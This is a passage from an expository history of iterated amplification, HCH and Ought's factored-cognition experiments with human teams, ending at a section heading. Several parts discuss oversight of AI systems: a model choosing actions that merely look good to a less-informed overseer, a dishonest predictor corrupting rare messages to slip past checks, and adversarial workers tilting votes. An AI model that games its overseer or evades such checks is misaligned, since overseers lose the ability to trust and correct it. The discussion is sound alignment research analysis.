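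Yudkowsky did not rule out that some arrangement of workers could produce the result. Enough clerks following simple rules can carry out any computation, including one that amounts to a general AI. His condition was that the workers must get there without carrying out such a computation, because otherwise they would be a Chinese Room Bureaucracy again. The bottleneck therefore combines a claim about capability with one about understanding. This makes it awkward to score, because even if a team did invent the method, Yudkowsky could still ask whether anyone in it had understood what they were doing.

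As Yudkowsky understood the plan, the one-day limit was there because nobody could collect enough training examples if each one took a person a month. He thought a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do nice things, but he believed the realistic starting point was agents duller than an average person. He was much less hopeful about those, and doubted that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

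He also argued that more rounds might not help. Suppose a neural network that plays Go chooses slightly better moves if it runs for longer. A developer trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first would reach after 100 steps, runs it for another 200, and repeats. If the original network eventually stops improving, this procedure only reaches that point sooner. Amplification has no outside score to improve against, so it can't get past the point where its starting agent would stop improving. Christiano agreed that the method can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he didn't consider this a strong objection. He thought people would eventually converge on good enough answers, even if each person had only a short time.

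On the bottleneck itself, Christiano said the obvious way to change Yudkowsky's mind was to run the experiment. He wouldn't attempt this particular invention, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he expected to manage tasks he thought were harder. He first wanted to know which tasks Yudkowsky would consider harder. He hoped to find simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions about decomposition differed, but the written exchange contains none. A later relay experiment with people came close to the one-day set-up, but the two men had not agreed beforehand on what its result would mean.

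The critic Yudkowsky was the first to make the general worry about decomposition concrete. He specified the workers and the goal precisely but did not say how large a team, or how many days, would count as a fair trial.

### Saunders's three pictures of HCH

William Saunders thought people often pictured the wrong system when they judged HCH. They imagined Bob, a stranger hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Bob reads a question, thinks briefly, and passes parts of it to other strangers. In this picture, any hope that the system is safe rests on Bob's good intentions and his human way of reasoning. Saunders found it hard to trust that such a system could keep growing without handing control, on purpose or by accident, to some unsafe process.

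He described two alternatives, both of which rely for safety on preparation by a research team led by Alice. In the first, the team writes down 100 million questions that it claims cover all human reasoning. For each question it lists the subquestions to ask and supplies simple code for combining the answers, so the "human" in HCH is just a lookup in this table. In the second, the team writes a manual on how to break questions down, tests it on many people, and gives it to Bob. Bob acts as a compressed version of the table, much as a translator can handle any ten-word sentence although nobody could list them all.

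This weakens one part of Yudkowsky's case, because a worker with a manual need not start from arithmetic. But he still has to absorb whatever he needs within a day, and somebody has to work out in advance what belongs in the manual. Wei Dai objected to this reliance on foresight. Some people liked Christiano's approach because a system that learns human reasoning might cope with problems its designers had not foreseen, and a table of rules loses that advantage. Saunders partly agreed, but replied that Alice's team could make the system more robust by adding entries, such as versions of each question with typing errors, or a thousand sanity checks to flag when something has gone wrong.

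Christiano used the term "core for reasoning" for a small set of simple questions that is enough to build arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. In *Universality and security amplification*, he gave about a 50 per cent chance that amplification, if it works well, would use an explicit core that people understand, and the same chance that it would use a messy one learned from humans.

### Ascription universality

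In 2019 Christiano tried to state exactly what the team has to be able to do. He called the property "ascription universality", choosing an awkward name on purpose so that better ones would still be available for an improved definition.

Let C be any computation, such as a neural network together with the process that trained it. Let A[C] be a question-answering team whose resources depend on how complex C is, and which may also be allowed to inspect C. An observer can find out what the team believes by asking it, but C may not answer questions at all, so the observer has to ascribe beliefs to it from its behaviour. For instance, if a chess program gives up a pawn to move its pieces out faster, an observer can credit it with a belief about what a pawn is worth. Different observers may ascribe different beliefs, and Christiano required the team to do at least as well as C under every reasonable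 method of ascription.

Write 𝔼¹ for the team's estimates, 𝔼² for the estimates ascribed to C, and 𝔼 for our own. The team's beliefs dominate C's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of estimates,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Whatever we learn about the two sets of estimates, we continue to trust the team's. If we learn that the team puts the chance of a budget overrun at 70 per cent and C puts it at 20 per cent, our own estimate should be 70 per cent, not something in between. The family of teams A is ascription universal if, for every computation C, the team A[C] dominates C in this way.

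One of Christiano's examples is a computation, C, that proposes a design for a computer with a hidden backdoor. If the backdoor would let an attacker take over, A[C] has to know about it. The design may still have a flaw that neither C nor A[C] detected, but C can't gain from a flaw that it detected and A[C] missed.

Christiano thought the alignment of iterated amplification depended largely on universality, because in his plan the team supervises the model. Suppose a model is trained to choose the action the team rates highest, and it picks a₁ over a₂. If we trust the team's judgment over the model's and our own, we must believe that a₁ is better. But if the model has information the team lacks, it may have chosen a₁ because a₁ looks good to the team, and training will reinforce the choice. Universality would therefore supply the informed oversight that Christiano needed in his reply to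 the X-and-only-X problem.

The definition of universality is relative to whoever applies it. Christiano noted that a procedure judged by Alice can't be universal from his own point of view unless Alice knows everything he knows. This is a problem for security amplification, because a worker who may read only fragments loses the know-how he can use only on large inputs. A team of such workers can be universal only from an equally impoverished point of view, and Wei Dai asked why anyone should trust that. Christiano replied that he expected the definition to change before anyone had to rely on it. He also thought that none of the practical versions he listed would be universal without additional mechanisms.

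Christiano was most worried about computations that "just work". Suppose a search through many programs finds one that predicts the stock market well by filling in a large table of numbers according to some mathematical rule. The numbers correspond to facts about the world, but nothing in the program shows which facts. The team must find a dictionary that links the table to the world, and Christiano hoped that this would not be much harder than finding the program. The 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge built a failure case on the possibility that it is much harder. Christiano had identified this weak point himself more than two years earlier.

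### Could HCH match Ramanujan?

Alex Zhu made the worry concrete early in 2019 in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan credited his insight to his family goddess. He compiled nearly 3,900 results, and other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them correct. If HCH is universal, it should be able to match an AI theorem-prover that works the way Ramanujan did. Zhu accepted that explicit, step-by-step reasoning is enough to check Ramanujan's results, but he saw no reason to think it could reproduce the intuitions behind them.

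Zhu quoted a well-known anecdote about a puzzle. The houses on a street are numbered from 1 to n, and the numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. If n is between 50 and 500, what are n and x? Ramanujan gave a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the whole class of problems. He said he knew the form of the answer as soon as he heard the question.

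A commenter in the discussion under *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* thought the story made him sound more mysterious than he was. Setting the two totals equal gives x² = n(n + 1)/2, which rearranges to

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians routinely solve with continued fractions. One solution, 577² − 2 × 408² = 1, gives n = 288 and x = 204. The commenter expected an experienced mathematician to see the connection within about a minute. The commenter also cited Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and was convinced that Ramanujan had worked out every step.

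The reply makes the example much less mysterious, but Zhu's distinction between checking and generating still holds. On this account, Ramanujan recognised the equation because he had spent hundreds or thousands of hours on that kind of mathematics. If the person in HCH has the same training, so does every copy in the tree. Otherwise, the copies must rely on explicit notes from one another, which may not produce the same recognition.

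Another commenter questioned an assumption Christiano had made in related work, that HCH can understand everything a computation has worked out if it gets k times that computation's budget, for a fixed and fairly small k. The commenter thought the team would have to reverse-engineer the theorem-prover, and that the budget for this could grow faster than proportionally, perhaps faster than any polynomial. For example, if understanding a computation of N steps took N² steps, understanding a million-step program would take a million times the program's own budget. Someone else replied with a weaker rule, under which the team rejects whatever it can't understand within the budget. That might be safe, but a less careful competitor would go on using the programs the team had rejected.

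### How errors add up

A commenter on Saunders's three pictures compared HCH to Chinese whispers, since each worker understands words a little differently and the differences accumulate. Saunders thought a good manual, with definitions and examples, could reduce the problem. Christiano, who was not a critic, had been the first to write about error accumulation, in October 2016. If a team combines ten decisions and each has a 1 per cent chance of being badly wrong, the result goes wrong nearly 10 per cent of the time. He warned that after several rounds of amplification the probability of failure could approach 1, even if it started exponentially small.

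A larger tree shows how quickly this happens. Suppose every worker asks ten subquestions, and there are three layers of workers below the one at the root. The tree then contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 workers. If each does his own part correctly 99 per cent of the time, and the final answer needs all of them, the probability that it is right is

0.99¹¹¹¹ ≈ 0.000014,

or about 0.0014 per cent. Now let three workers do each part independently and take the majority answer. If p is the probability that one worker is wrong, the majority is wrong with probability

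3p²(1 − p) + p³,

which is about one in 3,400 when p = 0.01. With five workers it is about one in 100,000.

| Layers below the root | Parts needed | One worker each | Three-way votes | Five-way votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% | 99.97% | 99.999% |
| 1 | 11 | 90% | 99.7% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 111 | 33% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 1,111 | 0.0014% | 72% | 99% |
| 4 | 11,111 | almost 0 | 4% | 90% |

An error does less damage in most real tasks than in the single-worker column. A transit report can still be useful if the estimate for one bus route is wrong, and workers can sometimes catch each other's mistakes. In one of the 2018 experiments, on finding the shortest path through a network, the hand-written program checked whether each suggested first step was possible and returned a question mark if it wasn't. Even so, Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of the effect on another puzzle.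 A team using the model's answers was slightly less accurate on problems one level deeper than the model alone was on the level before, because the team needed several of those answers to be right at once.

The voting columns depend on the conditions of the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, Shapley and Grofman state the theorem for voters who are equally competent, decide independently, and choose between two alternatives by simple majority. Real subquestions seldom have only two possible answers, and copies of one model are not obviously independent.

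Christiano's remedy, reliability amplification, was meant to get the benefit of voting when these conditions don't hold exactly. He imagined a worker who behaves well with probability 1 − ε and like an adversary with probability ε, and tried to combine such workers into a team that fails much less often than ε. Three workers talk for a while, propose one action each, and then vote for all the proposals they approve of. The chance that two or more of them are bad is roughly 3ε², small enough to ignore, and the chance that exactly one is bad is roughly 3ε. If the two good workers could only choose among the three proposals at random, the bad one would win a third of the time. The team would then fail with probability ε, the same as a single worker, so the vote helps only if good workers can recognise good proposals better than chance.

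Christiano listed several ways this could fail:

- There may be no agreed answer. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, each worker picks one of the 100 at random, and workers can't tell whether someone else's answer is good. Then no vote can push the failure rate below 1 per cent.
- A series of decisions may depend on one worker's private plan. If the team adopts the first step of that plan, the others can't take over when its author fails, unless all three have first agreed on a plan they share.
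- A bad worker who is much cleverer than the others can tilt the vote towards failures too subtle for them to notice.
- Workers who have to argue about proposals have less time to think of good ones.

Because of this lost time, reliability has a price in capability. Suppose one round of capability amplification adds Δ′ to the team's ability but multiplies its failure rate by R′, and one round of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R but costs Δ in ability. The two together make progress if

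Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

For example, if breaking questions down multiplies the failure rate by 10 and a round of voting divides it by 100, one round of voting offsets two rounds of amplification. Christiano thought the condition was quite plausible but not certain. He wrote that if reliability amplification didn't work well, cascading failures could well be fatal to the whole approach. He considered reliability amplification necessary mainly for models that imitate. If a model instead maximises a reward, an overseer who fails 1 per cent of the time changes the reward by only about 0.01, so the model should still avoid very bad actions.

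When the 2016 post reappeared on a forum in early 2019, readers asked about the agents' independence. One remarked that three identical agents can't usefully vote. Another pointed out that voting makes matters worse on questions where the agent usually fails. If workers are right 40 per cent of the time, a three-way majority is right only about 35 per cent of the time. Christiano had assigned such consistent failures to security amplification, but they also affect the arithmetic for ordinary mistakes. If a tenth of each worker's 1 per cent error rate comes from confusions that every copy shares, each part of the tree fails at least 0.1 per cent of the time however many workers vote on it, and the 1,111-worker tree is right at most 33 per cent of the time. Researchers only later measured the error rates needed to tell which of these figures best describes real models.

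Voting also requires more workers. If the three workers on each part agree on one set of subquestions, the total triples from 1,111 workers to 3,333. If each of the three asks their own ten subquestions and three workers answer each of those, the total grows to 83,793, about 75 times the original.

### How much slowdown is too much

Yudkowsky and Christiano both accepted that a safe method has to compete with unsafe ones. Yudkowsky said he would start to take a practical interest in Christiano's scheme if, among other conditions, it ran about 20 times slower than the alternative rather than a million times slower. He didn't believe a careful project could have a big enough advantage over its rivals to offset a millionfold slowdown. Christiano agreed, and was stricter, calling even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed".

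The figure of a million came from a suggestion Christiano had made in an earlier conversation, not from breaking questions down. Yudkowsky had asked how anyone could use a powerful, untrusted AI to imitate people faithfully. Christiano had suggested training a million different predictors, in the hope that at least one would aim only to predict accurately. The developers would look for cases where the predictors disagreed, check those cases against what real people did, and discard the predictors that were wrong.

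Yudkowsky tried to estimate how much checking this would take. Suppose a team sends a quadrillion messages, and a dishonest predictor only needs to corrupt one of a billion vulnerable ones. It can then shift about one millionth of its probability onto harmful messages, so each check against a real person provides very little evidence against it. He estimated that a million checks would lower its odds only slightly, that seven million would lower them a thousandfold, and that about 14 million would be needed to allow for predictors that got lucky. Each check takes a person a full day, so 14 million checks would take one person 56,000 years at 250 working days a year.

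Christiano answered that a few checks per bad predictor would probably be enough, given some tricky but manageable mathematics. He had suggested the million predictors as one possible approach but had since become pessimistic about it, partly because a million might not be enough. By then he preferred to verify models and make their reasoning transparent. Yudkowsky's objection to the scheme he had heard about was fair, but it doesn't show that a team of people and models would be a million times slower.

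The builders' main defence against objections about computation was that a team of copies doesn't have to be efficient. Christiano and colleagues wrote that collaboration "just needs to help *at all*", and gave the example of ten copies that do only 10 per cent better than one. The trained model then answers directly, so the team doesn't have to run each time a user asks a question.

In their experiments, training took roughly twice as much computation per question as ordinary training on correct answers. The system called the model and the predictor of the human's decisions between 3 and 10 times each to produce one training example, then trained on that example about 10 times, so producing examples took about as much computation as learning from them. This is well within Christiano's tenfold limit. But if a messy real question needed 100 calls to each and the example were still used 10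 times, training would take about 11 times as much computation by the same rough estimate, which is over the limit. The experiments also relied on hand-written decompositions, so they provide little evidence about how many calls a person would need.

"Helps at all" also leaves out what the model loses when it learns from the team. In the experiments, the model was always less accurate than the team. If the team does 10 per cent better than one copy and the model learns this perfectly, performance doubles in about eight rounds. If the model falls 5 per cent short of the team each time, doubling takes about sixteen rounds. If it falls 10 per cent short, each round multiplies performance by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so performance slowly declines. A small advantage is therefore enough only if the loss in distillation is smaller, and in 2018 nobody had measured either for people working on real questions.

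## Experiments with teams of people

By the summer of 2018, Ought had tried factored cognition only informally, with one person playing every worker. That person still remembered the whole question while answering each piece, so these trials couldn't show how workers cope when each sees only one piece. Ought (2018) planned tests with about five people to find out how much harder decomposition becomes with "true isolation". Over the next year and a half, Ought ran several series of experiments with teams.

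### Ten minutes per programmer

The larger of Ought's two experiments that autumn grew out of a game that Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the 2018 paper, had proposed after reading Christiano's blog. A team receives a hard programming problem, and each player has ten minutes to make progress and write a message for the next player. His sample problem was to find the smallest cube number for which exactly five arrangements of the digits are cubes. Shlegeris thought it was an open question how much the time limit would slow a team down.

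Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, made a forecast on Facebook before anyone had played, and reposted it years later. He predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would alone to solve the cubes problem, so the relay would need over 250 hours of work, or 1,500 players. He doubted that a relay would ever solve it unless the problem reached an expert who could solve it in one turn. His reason was that explaining an idea takes a long time, even between two copies of the same person. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible, though possibly because the fifth player would ignore the first four and solve it alone.

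Ben Goldhaber ran the game for Ought from September to November 2018. He used puzzles from the website Project Euler, which require some mathematical insight and a working program. Players shared a document for notes and an editor for code, and a chain ended when somebody computed the correct answer. The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

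Solving four of the 40 problems is a better result than it sounds, because the players had limited time. Their 48 hours of work averaged 72 minutes per problem, and the organisers estimated that one player working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes. Many chains therefore stopped at a point where a lone programmer might not have finished either, and 15 of the problems never got more than five players. On one of the solved problems, the players quickly built on each other's work. Another problem counted as unsolved even though 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by only 0.00000001.

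One participant later described bad turns in which the player opened a ten-page document about everything earlier players had tried, found no clear next step, and in a few cases spent the whole ten minutes reading. Turns went best when somebody had left a self-contained job. For example, the team needed a fast way to check whether a number is prime for one puzzle, and one person could program that in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

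The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours counting numbers that contain all ten digits and in which neighbouring digits differ by one. Their program kept a record of the digits it had already seen in each number, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as missing, and it was still there when the last player stopped. Each player had only ten minutes, which made it hard to understand a program of that size and also find the mistake, so each new player built on the faulty code. This case fits Christiano's warning about cascading errors well, although his proposed remedy of independent votes was not part of the game.

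Goldhaber and Owain Evans, who wrote up the experiment in 2020, had not run a controlled comparison and concluded only that relay is probably less efficient than solo work for inexperienced players on problems like these. They also pointed out that relay players work in a chain, where everyone can see the original problem and all the notes, whereas HCH is a tree in which a worker may see only a subquestion. Ought had already noted in December 2018 that some volunteers couldn't have solved the puzzles under any rules, so a failure might not be due to the ten-minute turns. Volunteers also tended to need several attempts before they learned to make a small contribution and leave the work tidy for the next person.

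The relay has the same form as Yudkowsky's example of one-day workers, but it is much easier. His workers had to invent something none of them knew, while a good player could have solved one of these puzzles in an hour or so. The relay's poor record gives his pessimism some support, but the support would be stronger if the players had practised together and the organisers had let the chains run longer.

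### Reading questions, one piece at a time

The other experiment that autumn organised the work as a tree of questions. Ought built a web application for it, Mosaic, in which a participant sees one question and can answer it or hand subquestions to others. Seven to ten people from OpenAI, Yudkowsky's institute and similar organisations met online for seven one-hour sessions. In six of the sessions they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of work.

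According to Ought, a question that takes one reader 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way. The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted, though Ought was confident that the same people could learn to solve them reliably with more practice and time. Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

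Christiano's tenfold limit applies to a trained system, not to people working by hand, so a slowdown of this size does not break it. But the slowdown did make the research expensive. An interesting question would take one person much longer than ten minutes, and Ought had to use human labor for the whole tree.

Ought tried to save time with "oracles", participants who know all the background and answer the dull subquestions directly, so that the others can work on the uncertain ones. This makes a test practical, but its result depends on a guess about which parts would have been easy. The 90-second limit also made people frantic. Ought came to prefer a limit on how many characters a participant could read and write, which isolates workers without rushing them.

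### Splitting up the judgment

In March 2019 Ought changed the task. Participants had been building an answer out of smaller answers, which Ought called factored generation. In the new task, called factored evaluation, they judged which of two finished answers was better by breaking that judgment into smaller parts.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. Any interesting task had needed an extremely large tree. Judging an answer is also often easier than producing one. For example, anyone can check a completed Sudoku. And if an expert or a trained model can already produce good answers, there is little point in reproducing them from small pieces. Finally, when a model can't copy a demonstration exactly, training it also requires judgments about which of its imperfect attempts is better.

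In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer for the website Pitchfork thought of an album, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts who had read the full review proposed different answers. One was honest, and the other was trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question again received an honest answer and a malicious one. A different judge, under the same limits, then had to choose between those two answers and could ask further questions. The experts could lie about anything except the words of the review and where they appeared.

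By October 2019 more than 60 people were spending a combined total of over 150 hours a week on the experiments, and Ought wrote that it had not yet shown that the method works reliably. Its staff had hoped that good strategies would emerge as participants tried to win, but most of the strategies suited only the particular rules and reviews used in the experiments. Ought decided that a few people with a background in probability and logic should work intensively on designing general strategies. This brought the project closer to an idea William Saunders had before he joined Ought that May, in which a research team would write a manual for the workers in HCH.

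The trees of subquestions were still too big. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching a decision on the top-level question. Ought then introduced a version in which the two experts agree to explore a single path down the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else.

### One step of an argument about a film

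For the last experiment in the series, which Ought reported in January 2020, the staff replaced the questioning with short written arguments. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether it was likely to be true or false, using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, tried to undermine each step but could do so only by adding more quotations.

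The judges never saw the review. One judge might receive a subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and another the main claim with its subclaims. Each judge used that evidence to estimate how likely the statement was to be true. At least four people judged each step. For comparison, some judges saw the main claim with no evidence (depth 0) or with quotations only (depth 1). The full version (depth 2) had subclaims between the main claim and the quotations, and about four steps per argument. The analysis covered 49 of these claim trees and 2,722 judgments.

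If any step in a tree failed, the whole tree failed and the claim was rejected. Because people could disagree about a step, the analysts had to choose which percentile of their judgments to use. The 25th percentile, for example, is a quarter of the way up from the lowest judgment to the highest. The analysts also had to choose the score that the judgment at that percentile must exceed for the step to pass. The results depended heavily on both choices.

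| Version | Percentile used | Score needed | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0, fitted afterwards | 72nd | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1, fitted afterwards | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2, fitted afterwards | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Depth 2 | 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Depth 2 | 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
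| Depth 2 | 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

After seeing the data, Ought chose the fitted settings to accept as many true claims as possible while rarely accepting false ones. With these settings, 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false claims were accepted at depth 2. Rejecting every claim without reading anything would have given an accuracy of 0.51. The two lower depth-2 results, 0.55 and 0.59, are hardly better than the fitted result for judges who had no evidence.

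Iterated amplification depends on an extra layer of work improving the answer, so the comparison between depths 1 and 2 matters a great deal. The fitted accuracies are 0.65 at depth 1 and 0.69 at depth 2, but Ought said its results didn't show whether the difference was significant.

With about seven judgments on each step, the 1st percentile is close to the lowest judgment, so the best rule that Ought found nearly gave the most sceptical judge a veto. The staff had expected to combine judgments to smooth out occasional mistakes, but they found that people disagreed widely about the same evidence. Most judges also tended to believe the statements. The average estimate was usually above 50 per cent even when the statement was false, so a simple average would have let more false claims through.

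### Missing evidence and missing context

Ought's staff reread the arguments that the method had misjudged at the 25th percentile and a required score of 50 per cent. Nine false claims had passed. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked that a necessary piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement was reaching the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims established that the film was political, that its reception was politically charged and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. They did not show that the reviewer was glad about the political statement, and the reviewer was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could not point this out, because no quotation from the review would show that the argument lacked evidence.

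Another false claim was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The expert who argued for it quoted two lines from the review, one saying that the activists are rich kids angry at their parents and the other that the film "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who reads only these lines has good reason to think the activists are teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties. Various remarks in the review make that clear, including one that a member of the group is a college graduate, but they are scattered over a text that might run to 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal had room for about 200. In Ought's description of the general pattern, a false claim of this kind looks more than 60 per cent likely to a judge given the quotation alone, and less than 10 per cent likely given the whole review.

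The rules of the experiment caused part of this failure. If they had let the second expert write "these people are too old for high school" and list the scattered remarks underneath, other judges could have checked each remark separately. Ought proposed a similar change but did not report trying it.

Some of the method's 12 rejections of true claims are harder to fix. One film review describes a woman called Ruth who deals with an old racist at work, sits in traffic behind a truck pouring out black smoke, and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a stranger in a bar. No single sentence gives much evidence of whether the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is warm, and a reader can tell that the reviewer liked the film. Ought expected larger trees to capture such things, and hoped that depth-5 trees would one day handle claims about whole collections of books.

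Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments also contributed substantially to eight of the 12 rejections of true claims. For several claims, the staff were no longer sure that the expert's label was correct. Better quality control could have raised accuracy without changing how the judges worked.

### How far the critics had named these problems

Both the critics and the builders of iterated amplification had anticipated the loss of context. Wei Dai predicted it in 2018 with his example of the French translator, and the paragraph about Ruth is a small instance, with ordinary readers in place of a translator. Armstrong also warned that a worker may lack the context that decides a simple case. Among the builders, Ought named isolation as the thing to measure before it ran any test with several people. Wei Dai deserves the most credit because he said what would be lost and why he thought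 splitting the task further would not restore it. Nobody tried deeper trees, so it is unknown whether he was right about the splitting.

The relay players had a different difficulty because they had all the context but no time to absorb it. Shah, a supporter of the approach, had predicted this almost exactly.

Critics came close to predicting the disagreement between judges. The reader who compared HCH to Chinese whispers expected workers to understand words differently, and Christiano's list of ways voting could fail included questions with no agreed answer. But none of them predicted that people who read the same few lines would differ so much over what the lines prove. It is also unclear how much this would matter to the real scheme, because HCH consists of copies of one person, who should disagree with each other less than strangers do.

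The judges' shared tendency to believe statements is more worrying for a system made of copies. Ought's data contain false statements that most judges believed, and adding more copies of the typical judge would only have made the wrong verdict on those statements more certain. Readers of Christiano's post on reliability had warned of this problem in early 2019.

In each of these experiments, at least one team member could have done the task alone with the full material. The results therefore show what is lost when a task is split, but they provide almost no evidence about Yudkowsky's larger doubt, which was whether short-lived workers can get past the limits of a single mind.

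### Wentworth's rant and the replies

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published an attack on the whole approach. He called it a rant and warned that it gave his underlying intuitions, which were less kind than his considered opinion. He argued that anyone who has worked at a company already knows that people are bad at splitting up intellectual work. HCH looked to him like an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that real bureaucracies fail even though most of the people in them are trying to help, because coordination is scarce and nobody is good at defining where one job ends and another begins.

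Wentworth used the relay experiment as confirmation. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless, that people kept repeating each other's work, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth concluded that the players had "utterly failed" to factor the problems well. His conclusion goes further than the organisers' and overlooks the chains in which players did build on each other's work.

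Wentworth also remembered predicting the failure. He wrote that Christiano told him about Ought's forthcoming experiment in the summer of 2019, and that he asked what the fallback plan was for when it inevitably failed. Christiano answered that he would go back to more foundational research, and by 2022 he had done so. But the relay experiment had ended in November 2018, so if Wentworth's date is right, his forecast concerned Ought's later work with judges, which gave a weak and unstable result but did not fail completely. Wentworth published his rant after all the results, so it can't count as a prediction of them.

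Shah replied that a bureaucracy of AI copies would differ from a human one in several ways. Each copy would be trying to do its task, with no career to look after. Developers could also work out an elaborate protocol once and give it to every copy, whereas an organisation has to train its employees one at a time. After 100 rounds with two subquestions each, the loop approximates a team of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which could use methods that no human organisation has been big enough to try. Wentworth accepted the point about protocols, and said that if the approach depended on it, testing it with people should be a high priority. He gave little weight to the point about size, since real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

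Wei Dai, who was also sceptical of HCH, thought that Wentworth was too confident, because economists mostly explain the inefficiency of organisations by their members' conflicting interests, and copies of one person would not have that problem. Wentworth answered that people who share a goal still have to find out what each piece of work is worth and what it takes to do. Another participant supported him with an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other but spent hours each week negotiating what everyone was allowed to do. Then they agreed that each person would pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they took on, and most of the negotiation stopped. Until then, they had not known how much their choices burdened one another. Workers in a tree, who see only their own questions, would have less of that knowledge than housemates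 do.

An engineer in the same discussion gave a clearer account of the difficulty than the rant did. He agreed that ten people can design a better device than one. In his experience, they do it by constantly explaining things to each other until their understanding overlaps, because the best solution to a problem with a laser is sometimes a different algorithm. Replacing the ten with 100 people who each spend a tenth of the time, he said, would wreck the project. The early objections were rarely this concrete about why context matters, but this one, like the rant, came after the experiments.

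Other replies concerned the tests themselves. Ought had used small groups of people without the techniques it had always expected to need, such as automating routine decompositions. In an earlier discussion of the experiments, one commenter had said that Ought deliberately picked tasks where success would help to show that the scheme is safe, such as having people who haven't read a textbook solve its hardest exercise. Failure at such a task is weak evidence against the scheme, which could work even if a few dozen people never succeed. This is a fair defence of factored cognition, but it also means that even if the critics were right, Ought's experiments were poorly suited to showing it.

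Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, did not want to trade real-world examples for and against factoring, which she called "an endless and uninteresting game". Wentworth replied that everyday work offers far more evidence than any experiment, at far lower cost. He granted that production lines and competitive markets divide work well, but argued that an alignment method must be able to split nearly every problem it meets, and that a single subproblem that cannot be split could ruin the result. He also said that a small team of copies of himself would do far better than he does alone. This nearly grants the 2018 paper's assumption that several copies can outperform one, though he was picturing colleagues who talk to each other, not isolated workers who each see a fragment of the problem.

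### Why Ought stopped

Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and began building Elicit, at first a tool for forecasters. The film-review report had promised larger trees and better instructions for judges. Wei Dai could find no follow-up. In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), he asked whether this was the final report and what that implied for the approach, but nobody replied there.

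A general shortage of money is unlikely to explain why Ought's experiments with people ended, since Ought (2020) announced $3.8 million in new donations that February. The price of human labour is a better explanation. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) says that "human work is too expensive" for the scale of reasoning Ought wanted to reach, and describes factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate as "yet unproven". The expense explains why Ought wanted machines to do the reasoning in the long run, but it doesn't explain why the experiments ended when they did.

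The closest thing to a direct explanation came in August 2022, in Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session. Its staff wrote that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right method. They could test factored cognition on essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts, and had no good reason to prefer one. When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether the task needed to be simpler or the method didn't work. The findings seemed brittle and unlikely to hold in any system that people would use. A product with real users would at least show them which tasks mattered.

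On this account, the obstacle that diverted the work was that the experiments could not answer the question they were designed to answer. Cheaper labour would have helped, since many chains and trees ended only because people ran out of time. But Ought still would not have known which task to choose, or whether a bad result was the fault of the participants, the rules or the idea. Ought did not conclude that the idea was wrong, since it went on to use decomposition inside Elicit.

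Most critics argued about whether the scheme would work and assumed that a test would show it. Wei Dai, however, doubted that early experiments such as Ought's could settle the matter. He was right that they would not, but his reason was the size of the trees, while Ought's main complaint was about the choice of tasks. Ought had seen part of the problem just as early. It wrote in its December 2018 report that differences in skill between relay players made it hard to tell whether decomposition had caused a failure, and a year later it still had no way to tell.

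## Experiments that trained or prompted models on decomposed tasks

In October 2018, while Ought's volunteers were passing programming puzzles down a chain, Christiano and colleagues published an experiment that ran the full training loop with a short program in place of volunteers. The program split every question correctly, so a failure could not be blamed on unskilled workers. Later experiments used language models as the workers on more realistic tasks involving novels, medical papers and exam questions, but each left out some part of the loop.

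### Powers of a permutation

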